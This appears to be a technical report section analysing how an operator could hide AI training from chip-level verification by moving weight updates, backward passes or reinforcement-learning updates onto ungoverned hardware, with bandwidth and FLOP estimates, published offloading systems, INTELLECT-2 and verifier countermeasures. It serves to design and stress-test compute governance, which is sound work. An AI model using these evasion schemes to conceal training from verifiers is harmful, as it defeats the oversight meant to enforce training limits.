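When one GPU with its own Grace CPU trains a model of 10 billion weights on 8,192 tokens per step, the passes take 1.23 seconds and the update takes 0.76, a ratio of 0.62. Transfers over NVLink-C2C add 0.09 seconds. Without overlap, the GPU is idle for 41 percent of the step, close to what Lian and colleagues measured with ZeRO-Offload. Over fifth-generation PCIe, it would be idle for 53 percent. A small lab can reduce this idle time by running several batches before each update, but it then updates the model less often.

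### Moving activations as well

An operator could also move the activations, which ZeRO-Offload leaves on the GPU. This slows training more than moving the update does, because the volume of activations grows with the amount of text.

In June 2026, PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* described a tool that does this for TorchTitan, PyTorch's software for training large models. The tool plans the whole step in advance. It copies selected activations to host memory during the forward pass and fetches them back shortly before the backward pass needs them. In tests on eight H100 GPUs, freeing 10 percent of peak GPU memory reduced throughput by less than 1 percent. Freeing 33 percent with a Llama 3 model, or 38 percent with a Qwen3 model, reduced throughput by 20 percent. Offloading left the numerical results bit-for-bit identical.

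Transfers barely slow training as long as the GPU has enough computation to do at the same time. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, speed dropped sharply once the tool moved more than about 10 to 12 GB. PyTorch reports a peak PCIe bandwidth of 300 GB a second, nearly five times what a single fifth-generation link carries in each direction. If the test machines had an unusually fast link, an ordinary server would slow down by more than these percentages.

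*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) considers offloading activations to host memory in Olmo-core, another training system, and rejects it. It reports that the GPUs produced activations about six times as fast as PCIe could carry them away. Eight GPUs offloading together would have sent about 3 TB a second into host memory, more than a server with two current CPUs can absorb. By comparison, moving the weight update in the reference run uses an average of about 4 GB a second of each host's memory bandwidth.

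An operator can reduce the volume by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing everything else during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. For the reference run, these inputs still come to about 5 GB per GPU per step, 37 times as much as the gradients, and they must cross the link in both directions. The GPU still holds a full set of activations for the layer it is working on.

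### Streaming the weights through the GPU

ZeRO-Offload leaves the 16-bit weights on the GPU. Its successor, *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021), can move those too, so that the whole model state sits in CPU memory or on solid-state drives (SSDs). Before each layer runs, every GPU fetches its own slice of that layer's weights over its own host link. The GPUs then assemble the layer from these slices, as in ZeRO's third stage, and send the gradients to the host during the backward pass.

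The host link carries 8 bytes per weight, including the gradient and an extra fetch of the weights to recompute activations. If each GPU processes its share of the text in one batch, this comes to 547 MB per GPU per step in the reference run, which a fifth-generation PCIe link carries in under 10 milliseconds. If the GPU splits its share into several smaller batches, the weights have to cross the link again for each one. The third stage also adds traffic between the GPUs.

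The measured slowdown was moderate. On one server with 16 V100 GPUs, ZeRO-Infinity trained models of 50 and 100 billion weights at more than 40 TFLOPS per GPU, with the weights in CPU memory and the optimizer state on SSDs. The same type of GPU reached about 62 TFLOPS on models of similar width when Rajbhandari and colleagues turned off all communication outside the GPUs, so streaming reduced speed by up to about a third. On 512 GPUs, ZeRO-Infinity trained a model with 500 billion weights as fast as the best existing method, but that run does not measure the slowdown from offloading because all the state stayed on the GPUs. The models with 5 to 20 trillion weights did use SSDs, and throughput fell from as much as 49 TFLOPS per GPU to 34 at the largest size, which the team attributed to very small batches.

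MegaTrain applies the same idea to a single GPU. While the GPU computes one layer, the CPU sends the next and gradients flow back. On a GH200, Yuan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model at 264 TFLOPS, 1.84 times the speed of DeepSpeed's streaming software and about two thirds of the rate assumed for each GPU in the reference run. Turning off advance loading cut throughput by 31 percent. On an A100 with an ordinary PCIe link, MegaTrain reached 122 TFLOPS with the same model, compared with 10 for DeepSpeed. Streaming therefore doesn't have to slow training nearly as much as early offloading software did.

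Streaming also changes what an inspector would find on the GPU. When Yuan and colleagues deepened a model from 28 layers to 180, the GPU memory set aside for its layers stayed at 3.83 GB, because the GPU held only a small part of the model at a time.

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, go a step further with a system called MemFerry. Its GPU can compute directly on weights in CPU memory, without first copying them into its own. This is slow for layers with heavy arithmetic but saves time for large, simple ones, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. MemFerry times every layer before training begins, then chooses among three methods for each:

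- copy the weights to the GPU before using them
- leave them in CPU memory for both passes
- leave them there for the forward pass and copy them in time for the backward pass

While the GPU works on layers that stay in CPU memory, the PCIe link can bring in others. In tests on A100 and V100 GPUs with third-generation PCIe, MemFerry was on average 1.32 times as fast as DeepSpeed's version of ZeRO-Offload, and at best 1.68 times as fast. A variant of MemFerry writes gradients straight into CPU memory, so they never occupy GPU memory. It could train models 1.52 times as large as ZeRO-Offload could, and on a V100 it was only 3.4 percent slower than the baseline.

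The GPU does all the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes, and the CPU only updates the weights. Most of the GPU tests used models below 7 billion weights on slow links, which leave more waiting to remove than current hardware does. Yao and colleagues also tested an extended version on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, training a 13-billion-weight model on four accelerators. Four neighboring accelerators relayed part of the data from the CPUs, which raised the bandwidth to a single accelerator from 53 to 86 GB a second. The extended version was up to 20.7 percent faster than DeepSpeed but at most 4 percent faster than MemFerry without the relays. In such a machine, data from the host can reach an accelerator without crossing that accelerator's own host link.

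### Optimizer state on solid-state drives

SSDs are cheap and hold far more than host memory, but they are much slower. In the reference run, each host would have to read and rewrite 6.6 GB of optimizer state per step. Rajbhandari and colleagues give a speed of about 25 GB a second for all the drives in one of their servers combined. At that speed, the transfers would take half a second, or 13 percent of the step. On a single drive, they could take as long as the step itself. *MLP-Offload* (2025) reports that DeepSpeed achieved about 3.2 GB a second on a drive with a peak write speed of 5.3 GB a second. MLP-Offload roughly doubled the speed for larger models, partly by spreading the state over the server's own drive and a file system shared by the whole cluster.

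Small batches make the problem worse, as the formula above shows. *GreedySnake* (2025) cites a measurement in which optimizer-step overhead reached 80 percent when training GPT-2 with SSDs, and notes that larger batches are the usual remedy. An operator hiding the reference run's optimizer state would not need SSDs, since each host's share fits easily in ordinary memory.

### Offloading as ordinary practice

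Honest developers also use offloading. NVIDIA's training library, Megatron Core, supports it, as do DeepSpeed and PyTorch. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the library's two versions. In one, the CPU stores the optimizer state and updates the weights, with what the paper calls "modest transfer overhead". In the other, as in L2L, the GPU still does the update, and the software keeps the optimizer state in host memory between updates. With the usual 12 bytes of state per weight, this second version would send 820 MB each way per GPU in every step of the reference run. That is six times the traffic of moving the update itself, so innocent offloading can produce more traffic than the suspicious kind.

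Large developers have a reason to use these options if their models are much bigger than the reference run's. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do, because they have very many weights but use only a fraction of them for each token. In the Megatron Core paper's worked example, the optimizer state and 32-bit weights take up 32.1 GB on each GPU, which is 16 percent of the memory the run requires. The run therefore needs about 200 GB per GPU, well over twice what an H100 has.

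Other recent work treats offloading as routine. *MoFa* (2025), a tool for predicting the speed of training runs, includes the CPU optimizer among its standard options, though it warns that transfers and updates take significant time. *HyperOffload* (2026) describes a scheduler that fetches the optimizer state during the backward pass, so the transfer fully overlaps with computation. In *LACCO* (2026), a method for training over slow networks, moving inactive optimizer state to the host had practically no effect on speed, although the test used only four workers and a model of half a billion weights.

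Even a scheme for proving honest training can require offloading. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer copies the optimizer state off the GPU at intervals, so that if a checker later challenges a step, the trainer can replay the run from the last copy. The trainer can copy less often when checks are rarer. If the checker picks one update in a hundred, and replaying an update takes as long as copying the state, the trainer spends the least time overall by copying about every 14 updates. A verifier using such a scheme would have to expect compliant operators to move optimizer state off the GPU regularly.

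Banning offloading outright would most affect developers with few GPUs. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two averaged more than one available H100 per student. A ban limited to large clusters would barely affect an honest operator of the reference run, which has ample GPU memory, but it would significantly burden a developer of large mixture-of-experts models, who may be short of memory even with thousands of GPUs.

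## Moving the backward pass of a 70-billion-weight run

Suppose the operator of the reference run moves both the backward pass and the weight update off the governed chips. The governed chips then run only forward passes, as they would when serving users. A pool of ungoverned processors receives the activations, computes the gradients, updates the weights and returns 140 GB of new 16-bit weights for the next step.

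The host CPUs are too slow for the backward pass, which takes $1.12\times10^{18}$ FLOP per step. At 3 trillion FLOP per second each, 128 hosts would need about 49 minutes for each step. The operator needs other accelerators, such as gaming GPUs or older data-center chips that nobody tracks.

### A speed-up of at most 1.5 times

The backward pass takes $4N$ of the $6N$ FLOP that training spends on each token, so the pool has to do twice as much arithmetic as the governed chips. If the pool can do $U$ FLOP a second, it needs $6NB/U$ seconds to train on a step of $B$ tokens alone. With the forward pass done elsewhere, it still needs $4NB/U$ seconds. The governed chips can therefore speed up the pool by a factor of 1.5 at most, however many of them there are. If they can do $G$ FLOP a second in total, then

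$$\text{speed-up} \le \min\left(1+\frac{G}{U},\ \frac{3}{2}\right).$$

Adding governed chips stops shortening the run once they are together half as fast as the ungoverned pool. A pool as fast as 683 of the reference run's GPUs would finish the run in 267 days alone, or in 178 days with 341 governed GPUs doing the forward passes. The other 683 governed GPUs could not shorten that further. A pool that would need five years alone would still need more than three with the governed chips' help. Whether an operator can hide a run this way therefore depends mostly on how many ungoverned processors it can get.

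To approach the limit, the governed chips and the pool have to work at the same time. The operator would divide each step's text into many small batches, so the pool can start on the first while the governed chips run the second. If the governed chips get far ahead, the pool has to store the activations that pile up.

The 1.5 limit comes from counting FLOP, and measured times give a slightly looser one. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed one layer of a 22-billion-weight model on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9, which would put the limit at 1.65. The backward pass took less than twice as long as the forward pass partly because their software does some of the backward pass's arithmetic while the GPUs communicate. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble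 Pipeline Parallelism*, give times for four models that imply limits from 1.68 for the smallest (1.5 billion weights) down to 1.58 for the largest (28 billion).

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra arithmetic of the backward pass as a physical constraint on anyone disguising training, because it consumes energy. Moving the backward pass to ungoverned processors doesn't save that energy, but nobody monitors the power those processors use.

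### 89 TB of activations per step

The pool can't compute gradients without the activations. Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA counted the bytes of activations each layer has to keep. A layer of a language model has an attention part and an MLP, which widens each token's list of numbers fourfold and then shrinks it again. With 16-bit numbers and a hidden size of $h$, the attention part stores $11h$ bytes per token, the MLP $19h$, and the two normalization steps before them $4h$, for a total of $34h$.

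This leaves out the attention scores, the results of comparing every token with the others. For GPT-3, they would add another $80h$ bytes. The operator would not send them, because recomputing them takes only 2.7 percent more FLOP for GPT-3.

With the reference run's hidden size of 8,192 and 80 layers, the activations come to

$$34 \times 8{,}192 \times 80 \approx 22\ \text{MB per token},$$

or 89 TB for a step of 4 million tokens. That is about 640 times the 140 GB of gradients that leave the GPUs when only the weight update moves.

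A governed GPU running at 400 trillion FLOP a second finishes the forward pass for one token in 0.35 milliseconds. It needs about 64 GB a second of bandwidth, or 510 Gbit/s, to send the activations away as fast as it produces them. A 400 Gbit/s network port would limit the GPU to 79 percent of its speed, even if the port carried nothing else.

The operator can lower each GPU's sending rate by using more governed chips. If all 1,024 share the forward passes and the run keeps its pace of 4.1 seconds per step, each GPU sends 170 Gbit/s and sits idle two thirds of the time. But the pool must still receive nearly 22 TB a second in total, enough to fill 435 links of 400 Gbit/s. An operator could build such a network inside one data center, but a pool in another city would need an extraordinary connection.

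### Sending less and recomputing the rest

To save bandwidth, the operator could send only the input to each layer and have the pool recompute the other activations. The layer inputs take up $2h$ bytes per token per layer, or 5.2 TB per step, and a busy governed GPU would send only 30 Gbit/s.

But to recompute the activations, the pool has to run the forward pass again, so it does $2N + 4N = 6N$ FLOP per token, the same as if it trained the model alone. In Korthikanti and colleagues' measurements, a backward pass with full recomputation took 19.5 milliseconds per layer, while the forward and backward passes together took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation, so the governed chips would have saved the pool 0.1 milliseconds per layer.

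Receiving the layer inputs helps more if the pool is short of memory, as a collection of gaming GPUs might be. Such a pool would have to recompute activations even when training alone, so it would run the forward pass twice and use $8N$ FLOP per token. With the layer inputs, it could skip the first forward pass and train 1.33 times as fast.

A run can also recompute only the activations that take little computation to reproduce. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports recomputing only the normalization steps and the simple functions between matrix multiplications, which halved the memory for each layer's activations with no loss of speed. If the reference run could save as much, a busy governed GPU would send about 255 Gbit/s, which is within its port's capacity.

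| What the governed chips send | Data per step | Rate per busy governed GPU | Pool's FLOP per token | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations except attention scores | 89 TB | 510 Gbit/s | about $4N$ | 1.5 |
| Only those that are costly to recompute | about 45 TB | 255 Gbit/s | slightly over $4N$ | just under 1.5 |
| Layer inputs only | 5.2 TB | 30 Gbit/s | $6N$ | 1.0 |

Bandwidth alone therefore doesn't rule out the split inside a data center, but the operator must either send tens of terabytes per step or gain nothing from the governed chips.

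### Moving only half of the backward pass

An operator could also separate the two products in each layer's backward pass: the input gradient $W^{\top}\delta$, which the layer below needs, and the weight gradient $\delta x^{\top}$, which the optimizer needs. (As before, $\delta$ is the sensitivity of the error to the layer's output.) *ZeroPP* (2024) explains that the first requires the weights and the second requires the layer's inputs, so software can compute them at different times.

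Qi and colleagues used this freedom to speed up pipeline training, in which each GPU holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. GPUs in a pipeline often wait for one another. Because the weight gradients aren't used until the weight update, a GPU can postpone computing them until it would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 A100s, this raised throughput by as much as 23 percent with similar memory use, and the training error at every step was identical to the last bit.

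An operator could instead send the postponed work to the ungoverned pool. The two calculations require about the same amount of arithmetic, so the pool would do only $2N$ FLOP per token, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 1.5 to 3. The pool would not have to return results layer by layer, as long as it finished before the next step.

This saves hardware but barely reduces the data sent. The pool needs both $x$ and $\delta$ for each matrix, and Qi and colleagues put the total at $32h$ bytes per layer and token, compared with $34h$ for the whole backward pass. The reference run would still send 84 TB per step. The data rate for each busy governed GPU falls to about 240 Gbit/s because the GPU now spends twice as long on each token.

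The governed chips would still go through the layers in reverse and hold each layer's activations until they reached it, which inference never requires. The operator would have hidden the weight gradients, their averaging and the weight update, but a verifier who can recognize input gradients would still detect training. Under a cap on training compute, the compute counted on the governed chips would fall by a third, compared with two thirds if the entire backward pass moved.

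The opposite division is worse for the operator. If the pool computes the input gradients and the governed chips compute the weight gradients, Korthikanti and colleagues' list of activations implies that about $20h$ bytes per layer per token go out and $18h$ come back. The governed chips would also hold the gradients that the operator wants to hide.

### Lower precision, larger models and mixtures of experts

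Rounding the activations to 8 bits would roughly halve the traffic, and rounding them to 4 bits would roughly quarter it. Together with Falcon's savings, 4-bit activations would reduce a busy governed GPU's traffic to about 64 Gbit/s. The limit of 1.5 would stay the same, since the pool would still do the same arithmetic.

The risk is that rounding makes the model worse. *SplitLite* (2026) warns that activations in language models span an extremely wide range, so simple rounding can severely damage fine-tuning. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the effectiveness of extreme rounding an open question. Both papers concern fine-tuning, which takes far fewer steps than the reference run's 3.75 million.

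A larger dense model is easier to split. A layer's activations grow with $h$, but its arithmetic grows with $h^2$, so the GPU has more time to send each byte. With a hidden size of 16,384, the rate per busy governed GPU would be about 255 Gbit/s instead of 510.

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, require more data transfer. They replace the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and each token uses only some of them. If the experts a token uses are together a quarter as wide as the reference run's MLP, the matrix multiplications take half as much arithmetic, but the activations shrink by only about a third, because attention and the normalization steps store as much as before. Each governed GPU would then have to send data about 30 percent faster to stay busy. Mixture-of-experts models also have more weights, so more data has to come back after every step.

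### Published systems that split training

Several research groups have built systems that divide training between a weak device and a strong one. Most use split learning, in which a phone keeps its owner's data and a server does most of the computation. The phone runs the model's first few layers and sends their output to the server. The server runs the remaining layers forward and backward, then returns the gradient of the error with respect to that output, which the phone needs for its own backward pass.

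Splitting the model between layers requires far less traffic than splitting the forward pass from the backward pass. For the reference run, one split between layers would require sending 66 GB per step in each direction, compared with 89 TB of activations for a split between passes. But each side would run both passes on its own layers, so the backward pass would still be visible on the governed chips.

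In *Just Talk Once*, Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) measured the overhead with three smartphones and two small NVIDIA boards, connected over Wi-Fi to a server with two A800 GPUs. Each device held the first two layers of a model. In the common "U-shaped" design, the device also computes the error, which keeps the correct token hidden from the server. Activations and gradients then cross the network twice in each step. Geng and colleagues instead had the device send the correct token in encoded form so that the server could compute the error.

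With an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a set of exam questions, the U-shaped design sent 5.86 GB and took 865 minutes, while the new design sent 2.88 GB and took 462 minutes. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7 and 72.5 percent. In nearly all the U-shaped runs, total time rose in proportion to traffic, which suggests that the network limited their speed. Even the largest of these runs sent less than 12 GB in total, a tiny fraction of what the reference run would have to send in one step.

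A "one-shot" version comes closer to what an operator would want. Each device runs a single forward pass over its data, uploads the activations and goes offline, and the server trains on the stored activations. The device never runs a backward pass, but its layers stay fixed, and the server still runs both passes on every layer it trains.

An operator could imitate this by freezing the lower half of the reference model and running it on governed chips. The pool would then do $3N$ FLOP per token, compared with $4N$ if it ran the frozen half itself, so the governed chips would speed it up by a third. The frozen half would have to come from an already trained model.

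Split learning also has ways of reducing traffic that would not help the reference run. *SplitCom* (2026) reuses activations from earlier passes over the same data, which cut traffic to the server by 80 to 97 percent in tests on two GPT-2 models. This works because the fine-tuning method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so the activations for a given text barely change. When a developer trains a model from scratch, all the weights change and most of the text is new.

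### Fine-tuning a frozen model

LoRA raises the limit on the speedup from 1.5 to about 2, so the governed chips could double the pool's speed. The backward pass still has to carry sensitivities down through the frozen layers, but it can skip their weight gradients, so it takes about $2N$ FLOP per token instead of $4N$. LoRA doesn't shrink the activations, however. In *MobiLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that for fine-tuning a model of 1.3 billion weights, LoRA reduced the optimizer state from 7.5 GB to 0.07 GB, while the activations rose from 10.9 to 12.0 GB.

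MobiLLM goes further and removes the backward pass through the original model. A mobile device runs the frozen model forward and sends some of its intermediate results, rounded to 4 bits, to a server. The server feeds them into a small "side network" and trains only that. All the trainable weights are outside the frozen model, so no sensitivities have to travel back through it. The device can run forward passes continuously because it never waits for new weights.

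This division is not bound by the limit of 1.5 because the side network is so small. In Li and colleagues' tests with the 1.3-billion-weight model, the side network had at most 0.49 percent as many weights as the model. Training a side network of that proportion for a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.5 percent as much arithmetic as the forward pass, not counting the output layer, so the governed chips could do nearly all the work. If each of the 80 layers sent its output at 4 bits per value, a busy governed GPU would need only about 7.5 Gbit/s of bandwidth.

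The forward pass also takes little more memory than ordinary inference. MobiLLM used 4.49 GB on the device, compared with 4.40 GB for inference and 20.9 GB for full fine-tuning. In a later version, *Eco-MobiLLM* (2025), the device runs each text through the model only once. The server stores the results and reuses them for as many rounds of training as needed.

MobiLLM produced a slightly less accurate model than the methods it was compared with. It averaged 81.0 to 81.3 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 83.6 for full fine-tuning and up to 83.0 for LoRA. Li and colleagues tested only two models, neither above 1.3 billion weights, and these tests provide little evidence about whether training a side network could give a large model a substantially new skill.

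No operator could train the reference model from scratch this way, because the method needs a finished model to start from. A training ban that also covers fine-tuning is much more vulnerable to this method, because the governed chips would run a permitted model with fixed weights, and the training itself would need only a small amount of ungoverned hardware.

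## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning split between two pools of hardware

Splitting pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, requires ungoverned processors to do two thirds of the arithmetic and, in the reference run, to receive up to 89 TB of activations per step. Both obstacles are smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it has written itself. Developers now routinely add this stage after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning and programming.

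### The training loop

Reinforcement learning repeats four operations:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of problems. These answers are called rollouts.
2. Software scores each rollout, for example by checking a mathematical result or running a program against tests.
3. A trainer runs forward and backward passes on the rollouts, and the optimizer changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
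4. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

In the most common method for reasoning models, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers each problem several times, and the trainer compares the answers with one another. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the trainer can discard the whole group.

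Generating rollouts takes only forward passes, the same work as serving users. The generators send back very little data, because the trainer needs only the text and the scores and can compute the activations itself. At 4 bytes per token, 4 million tokens come to 16 MB, less than a five-millionth of 89 TB. Most of the traffic consists of new weights sent from the trainer to the generators.

Developers already run generation and updates on different machines for their own convenience. *When Shards Fly* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "disaggregated" when each of these two jobs has its own pool of GPUs. In the synchronous form, both pools pause until every generator has installed the new weights. The asynchronous form avoids this pause. For example, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that model's generators produced rollouts continuously, and the trainer made an update whenever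 enough had accumulated.

### The update's share of the arithmetic

Generating a token takes $2N$ FLOP and training on it takes $6N$, where $N$ is again the number of weights. If the trainer uses a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens, the update's share of all the arithmetic is

$$\frac{6f}{2+6f}.$$

Suppose governed chips generate all the rollouts and an ungoverned pool does only the updates. The pool then does $6fN$ FLOP per generated token, instead of the $(2+6f)N$ it would do if it also generated the rollouts, so the governed chips can speed up the pool's work by a factor of at most $1+1/(3f)$.

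| Fraction of generated tokens trained on | Update's share of FLOP | Greatest speed-up of the ungoverned pool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 1.3 |
| One eighth | 27% | 3.7 |
| One fiftieth | 6% | 18 |

The limit for moving the whole backward pass in pretraining was 1.5. In reinforcement learning, the limit is even lower if the trainer uses every token, but the protection it gives disappears as the trainer uses a smaller share of them.

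### The INTELLECT-2 run

In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained openly on two separate sets of machines. A trusted central cluster updated the weights, while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own hardware, which included full servers of H100s. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives no GPU count for the central cluster but reports that consumer GPUs were enough for generation.

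The team started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and ran its experiments over two weeks with 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. In each round, the generators wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the trainer used these 4,096 answers for eight optimizer steps. Before training, it discarded any set of 16 answers that had all earned the same reward and requested more until the batch was full, which added to the generators' work but not to the trainer's.

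Generation took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, though Jaghouar and colleagues also use a rounder figure of four. The update therefore accounted for 18 to 20 percent of the total. By the formula above, this corresponds to training on one generated token in 12 to 14. The real fraction may have been smaller, because the trainer did about $10N$ FLOP per token rather than $6N$. It ran an extra forward pass to compute each token's probability, and it recomputed activations to save memory. If the reported ratio includes this work, the trainer used about one generated token in 20.

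After each round, the trainer sent 62 GB of weights through a network of relay servers. The transfer took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second, a speed that a good commercial internet connection can reach. In the main run, the generators then needed about 29 minutes to produce a full batch of checked rollouts. The whole cycle took 43 minutes, or about two of the trainer's 21-minute rounds. The trainer therefore worked with rollouts from weights two rounds old, and its GPUs were hardly ever idle.

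To check that old rollouts would do no harm, the team first trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on rollouts up to four steps old. Its rewards rose just as they did without a delay. With its one-step delay, ZeRO-Offload applies a gradient to weights that have since changed. Jaghouar and colleagues consider delayed rollouts less harmful, because a slightly outdated model can still write a correct solution for the trainer to learn from.

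The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) says the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The run shows that the logistics work over ordinary internet connections, but it is weak evidence of how much a split run can improve a model.

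### Why the update needs even less hardware than its FLOP suggest

A GPU is much less efficient at generating text than at training a model. During training, it processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight it reads from memory for all of them. When it generates text, each new token depends on the ones before, so the GPU has to read the weights again for every token.

When a server with eight H100s holds the 70-billion-weight reference model, each GPU stores 17.5 GB of weights and needs about 6 milliseconds to read them. In that time, the eight GPUs could do the arithmetic for about 130 tokens at the rate they sustain in training. If the server is writing fewer than 130 answers at once, its arithmetic units wait for memory. It must also store and reread data about the earlier tokens of every answer, which limits how many long answers it can write at once.

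Uneven answer lengths waste more time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DORA* that the longest 1 percent of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, in an open benchmark and in production at the Chinese company Meituan. A synchronous system has to wait for these answers while most of its accelerators sit idle. DORA instead keeps several versions of the weights running at once, so a long answer can finish on the version that started it. Meituan used the system on thousands of accelerators to train a model with about 500 billion weights.

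According to Hu and colleagues, generation takes 50 to 80 percent of the time in each step. If the trainer used every token, generation would take only 25 percent of the FLOP. If there were also no other delays, accelerators would do between a third and a twelfth as many FLOP per second in generation as in training.

Write $r$ for this ratio. The update's share of hardware time is

$$\frac{6f}{2/r+6f}.$$

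With $f$ at one eighth and $r$ at one fifth, the update takes 7 percent of the hardware time but 27 percent of the FLOP. An operator that has to hide the update therefore needs fewer processors than a FLOP-based estimate would give.

### How old the weights can be

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer delays in an asynchronous system. A trainer with four A100s sent weights over limited internet connections to a pool of RTX 5090s, which are gaming GPUs. Renting an RTX 5090 cost $0.35 an hour, and an A100 cost $3.06. For a model of 8 billion weights, ECHO-2 reached the same AIME score as systems that ran everything on eight A100s, at 33 to 36 percent lower cost.

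Reward and accuracy stayed within about 5 percent of the synchronous baseline when the delay was limited to six steps, but training became unstable when the limit was eleven. In a test with QwQ-32B, the model behind INTELLECT-2, ECHO-2 generated rollouts on 76 RTX 5090s. It trained the model about as well as Prime Intellect's software did with ten H100s on a fast local network, but cost only 4.6 percent less.

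The delay that a run can tolerate determines how slow the weight transfers can be. Suppose the trainer publishes new weights every $\kappa$ steps, each step takes $T_{\text{train}}$ seconds and uses $R$ rollouts, and the generators together produce $\mu$ rollouts a second. Song and colleagues show that the trainer never has to wait if

$$\kappa\,T_{\text{train}}\ \ge\ T_{\text{bcast}}+\frac{\kappa R}{\mu},$$

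where $T_{\text{bcast}}$ is the time the new weights take to reach the generators. In their system, $\kappa$ is normally one less than the permitted delay.

The generators can shorten the transfer by passing pieces of the weights to one another while still receiving the rest. In a test with nine machines, this cut the delivery time from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds and the trainer's waiting time from 132 seconds to zero.

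INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 ran their updates on data-center GPUs and used mixed or consumer hardware for generation. An operator evading a training ban would reverse this, using monitored data-center chips for generation and a hidden pool of hardware for updates. The training loop would be the same, but the GPUs running the updates need fast links to one another and enough memory for the optimizer state, so scattered gaming GPUs would be less suited to updates than to generation.

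### Hiding only the updates

A researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has applied this reasoning to verification. If a verifier inspected nearly all of a developer's chips and let them run only inference, the developer could still use them to generate rollouts and do the updates on a small undeclared pool. In the post's example, the pool has 5 percent of the developer's compute, which a foreign government might fail to find. The researcher thinks training could then continue at close to its former efficiency, because most rollouts teach a model little and the pool would need to train on only the best 5 percent or so.

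If the reference run's 1,024 governed GPUs made up 95 percent of the total, the hidden pool would have 54 GPUs. By comparison, hiding the backward pass in pretraining took the equivalent of 683 GPUs.

A 5 percent share is enough only if the trainer can learn from a small fraction of the generated tokens. If the update takes 5 percent of the FLOP, the trainer can use one token in 57. The author cites evidence that learning begins to suffer when the trainer uses only a sixteenth of the rollouts, at which point the update takes 16 percent of the FLOP. But if each GPU performs a fifth as many FLOP per second in generation as in training, a pool with 5 percent of the GPUs can train on one token in 11, about the same as in INTELLECT-2. The example is therefore realistic, but only because generation uses GPUs so inefficiently. More efficient generation would raise the share of hardware that the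 operator had to hide.

Harder problems would lower training's share of the compute. When a model rarely finds a correct answer, the generators have to produce many more rollouts for each useful one. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow for this reason. Prime Intellect also planned to increase that share because generators do not need to communicate with one another.

The author of the post names three measures and expects any one of them to make such training infeasible with current algorithms:

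- The verifier accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory as the work of declared models.
- The verifier erases the chips' memory every few minutes.
- The verifier recomputes outputs precisely enough that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could be anything other than declared inference.

When the post appeared, the author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. But according to a note added later, the measures are feasible at short notice, memory checks and recomputing outputs in particular will probably work, and prototypes of some measures are expected within a few months. The author expects such measures to delay a developer by at least a year, but warns that new training algorithms could get around them, especially if AI systems do much of the research.

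The argument applies only to reinforcement learning. The operator needs a capable pretrained model to start from, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A ban that takes effect before such a model exists would still be protected by the arithmetic of pretraining.

### Getting new weights to the generators

The hidden trainer has to keep sending new weights to the governed chips, which is quick inside an ordinary data center. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, reported copying Kimi K2's about one trillion weights from 32 training servers to 16 inference servers in 7.5 seconds.

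A verifier could slow the transfer by limiting each server's data rate. At 1 MB a second, a 140 GB copy of the reference model would take about 39 hours to arrive. Under Song and colleagues' condition, with a delay of six steps and new weights every five, each training step would have to last at least 7.8 hours. A run of 400 steps would take more than four months, whereas INTELLECT-2's trainer would finish 400 rounds in about six days.

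But the trainer does not have to send every weight each time. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a training step leaves about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights exactly the same. Nearly every weight receives a gradient, but reinforcement learning uses a very low learning rate, so most changes accumulate in the optimizer's 32-bit copy until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit weights. The generators use only the 16-bit weights, so they can rebuild the new model exactly if the trainer sends just the values that changed.

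For a model of 7 billion weights, this reduced each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. At the same ratio, an update to the reference model would be 1.4 GB and take 23 minutes to send at 1 MB a second, about as long as one of INTELLECT-2's rounds.

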